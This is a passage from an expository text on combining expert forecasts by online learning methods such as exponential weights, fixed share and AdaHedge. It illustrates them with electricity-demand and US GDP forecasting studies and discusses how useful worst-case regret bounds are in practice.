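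The last failure is low regret against a class in which every member is poor. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so it cannot correct an error that all the experts share. In such a case, regret stays low while the learner's loss rises, and the errors of all experts have the same sign. In March 2020, France's lockdown abruptly changed electricity demand, and models trained on earlier years made large errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on daily demand from January 2019 to January 2021, using seven models trained on data up to 2018. They added 16 experts that regress recent demand on the seven forecasts, most of which give less weight to older days, with memories of 20 to 5,000 days. Combining all 23 by regret matching, applied to the slope of the squared loss, reduced the root mean squared error by 34.7% compared with the same procedure on the seven models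 alone.

### Combining electricity forecasts

Devaine and colleagues compared several procedures with a simple average on two data sets. The French set covers 320 days in 2007 and 2008, or 15,360 half-hours. Its 24 experts are variants of three statistical models fitted to the preceding five years. The Slovakian set covers one hour of the day over 1,095 days and has 35 experts, but how they were built is unknown. All procedures in the lower half of the table adjusted their parameters during the run.

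| Root mean squared error | France (GW) | Slovakia (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.724 | 31.1 |
| Best single expert, in hindsight | 0.782 | 30.4 |
| Best fixed weights, in hindsight | 0.683 | 29.2 |
| Exponential weights | 0.724 | 30.7 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 0.640 | 28.4 |
| Fixed share | 0.658 | 27.8 |
| Fixed share, gradient version | 0.623 | 28.5 |

Ordinary exponential weights gained nothing over the simple average in France and about 1% in Slovakia. The procedure is designed to do nearly as well as the best single expert, and in France that expert did worse than the simple average. It did worse partly because some French experts were active mainly when forecasting was hard, and the study scored each expert only when it was active.

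The gradient version aims to match the best fixed weighted average instead. It replaces each expert's loss with the slope of the squared loss at the combined forecast, multiplied by the expert's own forecast. Suppose the combined forecast is 50, the outcome is 52, and two experts forecast 49 and 56. The expert that forecast 49 was closer, so ordinary exponential weights would shift weight towards it. The gradient version shifts weight towards the other expert, because more weight on it would have brought the combined forecast closer to 52. The gradient version reduced the error to 12% below that of the simple average in France and 9% below it in Slovakia.

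The better procedures also made fewer large errors. The gradient version of fixed share clearly beat the best fixed weights between noon and 9 p.m. but did slightly worse than them between 6 a.m. and noon, when its weights were at least 18 hours old.

In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey ran the same model of French demand on three different weather forecasts, combined the results, and found much less to gain.

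| Root mean squared error, one day ahead (MW) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather forecast | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| Simple average | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights, fitted on 2021 and 2022 | 1,085 | 961 |
| Weights updated by an expert-advice procedure | 1,090 | 958 |

The updated weights were 0.6% better than the simple average in 2023 and 0.1% worse in 2024. De Vilmarest and colleagues chose the fixed weights because they were simple and about as accurate. The weights combined three versions of one model, so a learner could gain little by adjusting them.

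Competition results are more favourable, but they do not isolate the effect of the weighting. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) reports that two of the top three teams in a contest to forecast a large city's electricity demand during lockdown combined experts in this way.

### Forecasting economic growth with 1,000 networks

The experts in *From Many Models, One* are *echo state networks*, neural networks whose internal connections are drawn at random and then fixed. Only the output layer is fitted to data, so producing many networks takes little computation, but their accuracy depends heavily on the random draw. The study forecasts quarterly growth in US GDP from 33 monthly and daily indicators. It fits 1,000 networks to data from 1990 to 2007 and combines their forecasts over the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. It repeats this for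 16 pools, which differ in network design and in which settings vary within the pool.

The table gives the mean squared error as a fraction of the error from always forecasting the average growth before 2008. An autoregression, which predicts growth from the previous period's growth, scores 0.758. The last column compares each method with a single network chosen by cross-validation on data from before 2008, averaged over 100 new draws of each pool.

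| Method | Error in the 16 pools | Pools where it beats the simple average | Pools where it beats the autoregression | Pools where it beats the pre-selected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.730 to 0.918 | | 4 | 0 |
| Follow the leader | 0.465 to 0.907 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Exponential weights, decreasing rate | 0.558 to 0.846 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| AdaHedge | 0.484 to 0.711 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

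The weighted procedures did much better against the simple average here than in the electricity studies, because the networks differ widely in quality and the simple average gives the poor ones the same weight as the good ones. Exponential weights with a decreasing rate did less well against the pre-selected network, which beat it in seven pools. Its results depend on a constant, set at 10,000 in the study, that has to suit the scale of the losses. Following the leader and AdaHedge need no such constant. Following the leader did worse than the simple average in two pools, both of which included many networks with unsuitable settings.

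These results come from a single 48-quarter period with one severe recession. Drawing new networks 100 times shows that the gains do not depend on a lucky draw, but not how the methods would perform in another period.

Simulations in the same study help explain when averaging does best. The outcome depends on 30 variables, and each expert is a regression fitted to 100 observations, using five of those variables chosen at random. The simple average has a mean squared error 2.6% below that of the best single expert, while the error from following the leader is 3.3% above it. Averaging helps here because each expert uses only part of the information, and the average combines those parts. If the list also includes an expert that uses the true relationship, the simple average is 52% worse than that expert and following the leader is only 1% worse.

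### Do worst-case bounds say anything about practice?

The GDP study supports the charge that they do not. With 1,000 experts and 48 rounds, the worst-case bound for the decreasing rate is 18, and the largest possible loss is 48. The bounds that assume a clear best expert are far more than the largest possible loss. If that expert is better by 0.1 per round, the bound for following the leader is about 1,780 for independent losses and at least 8,700 for the study's version with serially dependent losses. In simulations, dependence hardly affected the actual regret. Following the leader often gave the best results, although it has no useful worst-case guarantee.

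The result is different for the French electricity data. With the full range of 8,600 for the squared error, the general bound allows a root mean squared error of about 9.4 GW, which is too large to be useful. A calculation that uses the curvature of squared loss gives a much tighter bound. If no expert is wrong by more than 5 GW, exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.02 has a total regret of at most 50 ln 24, or 159, however long the series. If we ignore the daily updates and the experts' inactive periods, this guarantees a root mean squared error of at most 0.789 GW, compared with 0.782 GW for the best expert. Devaine and colleagues tried this rate and got an error of 0.784 GW.

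The bound was accurate, but the best single expert was a poor target because it did 8% worse than a simple average. The gradient version improved on the average because it has a better comparison class. For a long series with a few experts and a realistic loss range, the bound can predict performance well, and the forecaster's main task is to choose the comparison class. When the series is short and there are many experts, the bound is too loose to help the forecaster choose between procedures, which then requires testing them on past data. The forecaster can tell which case applies before starting by computing the bound for the planned number of experts and rounds.
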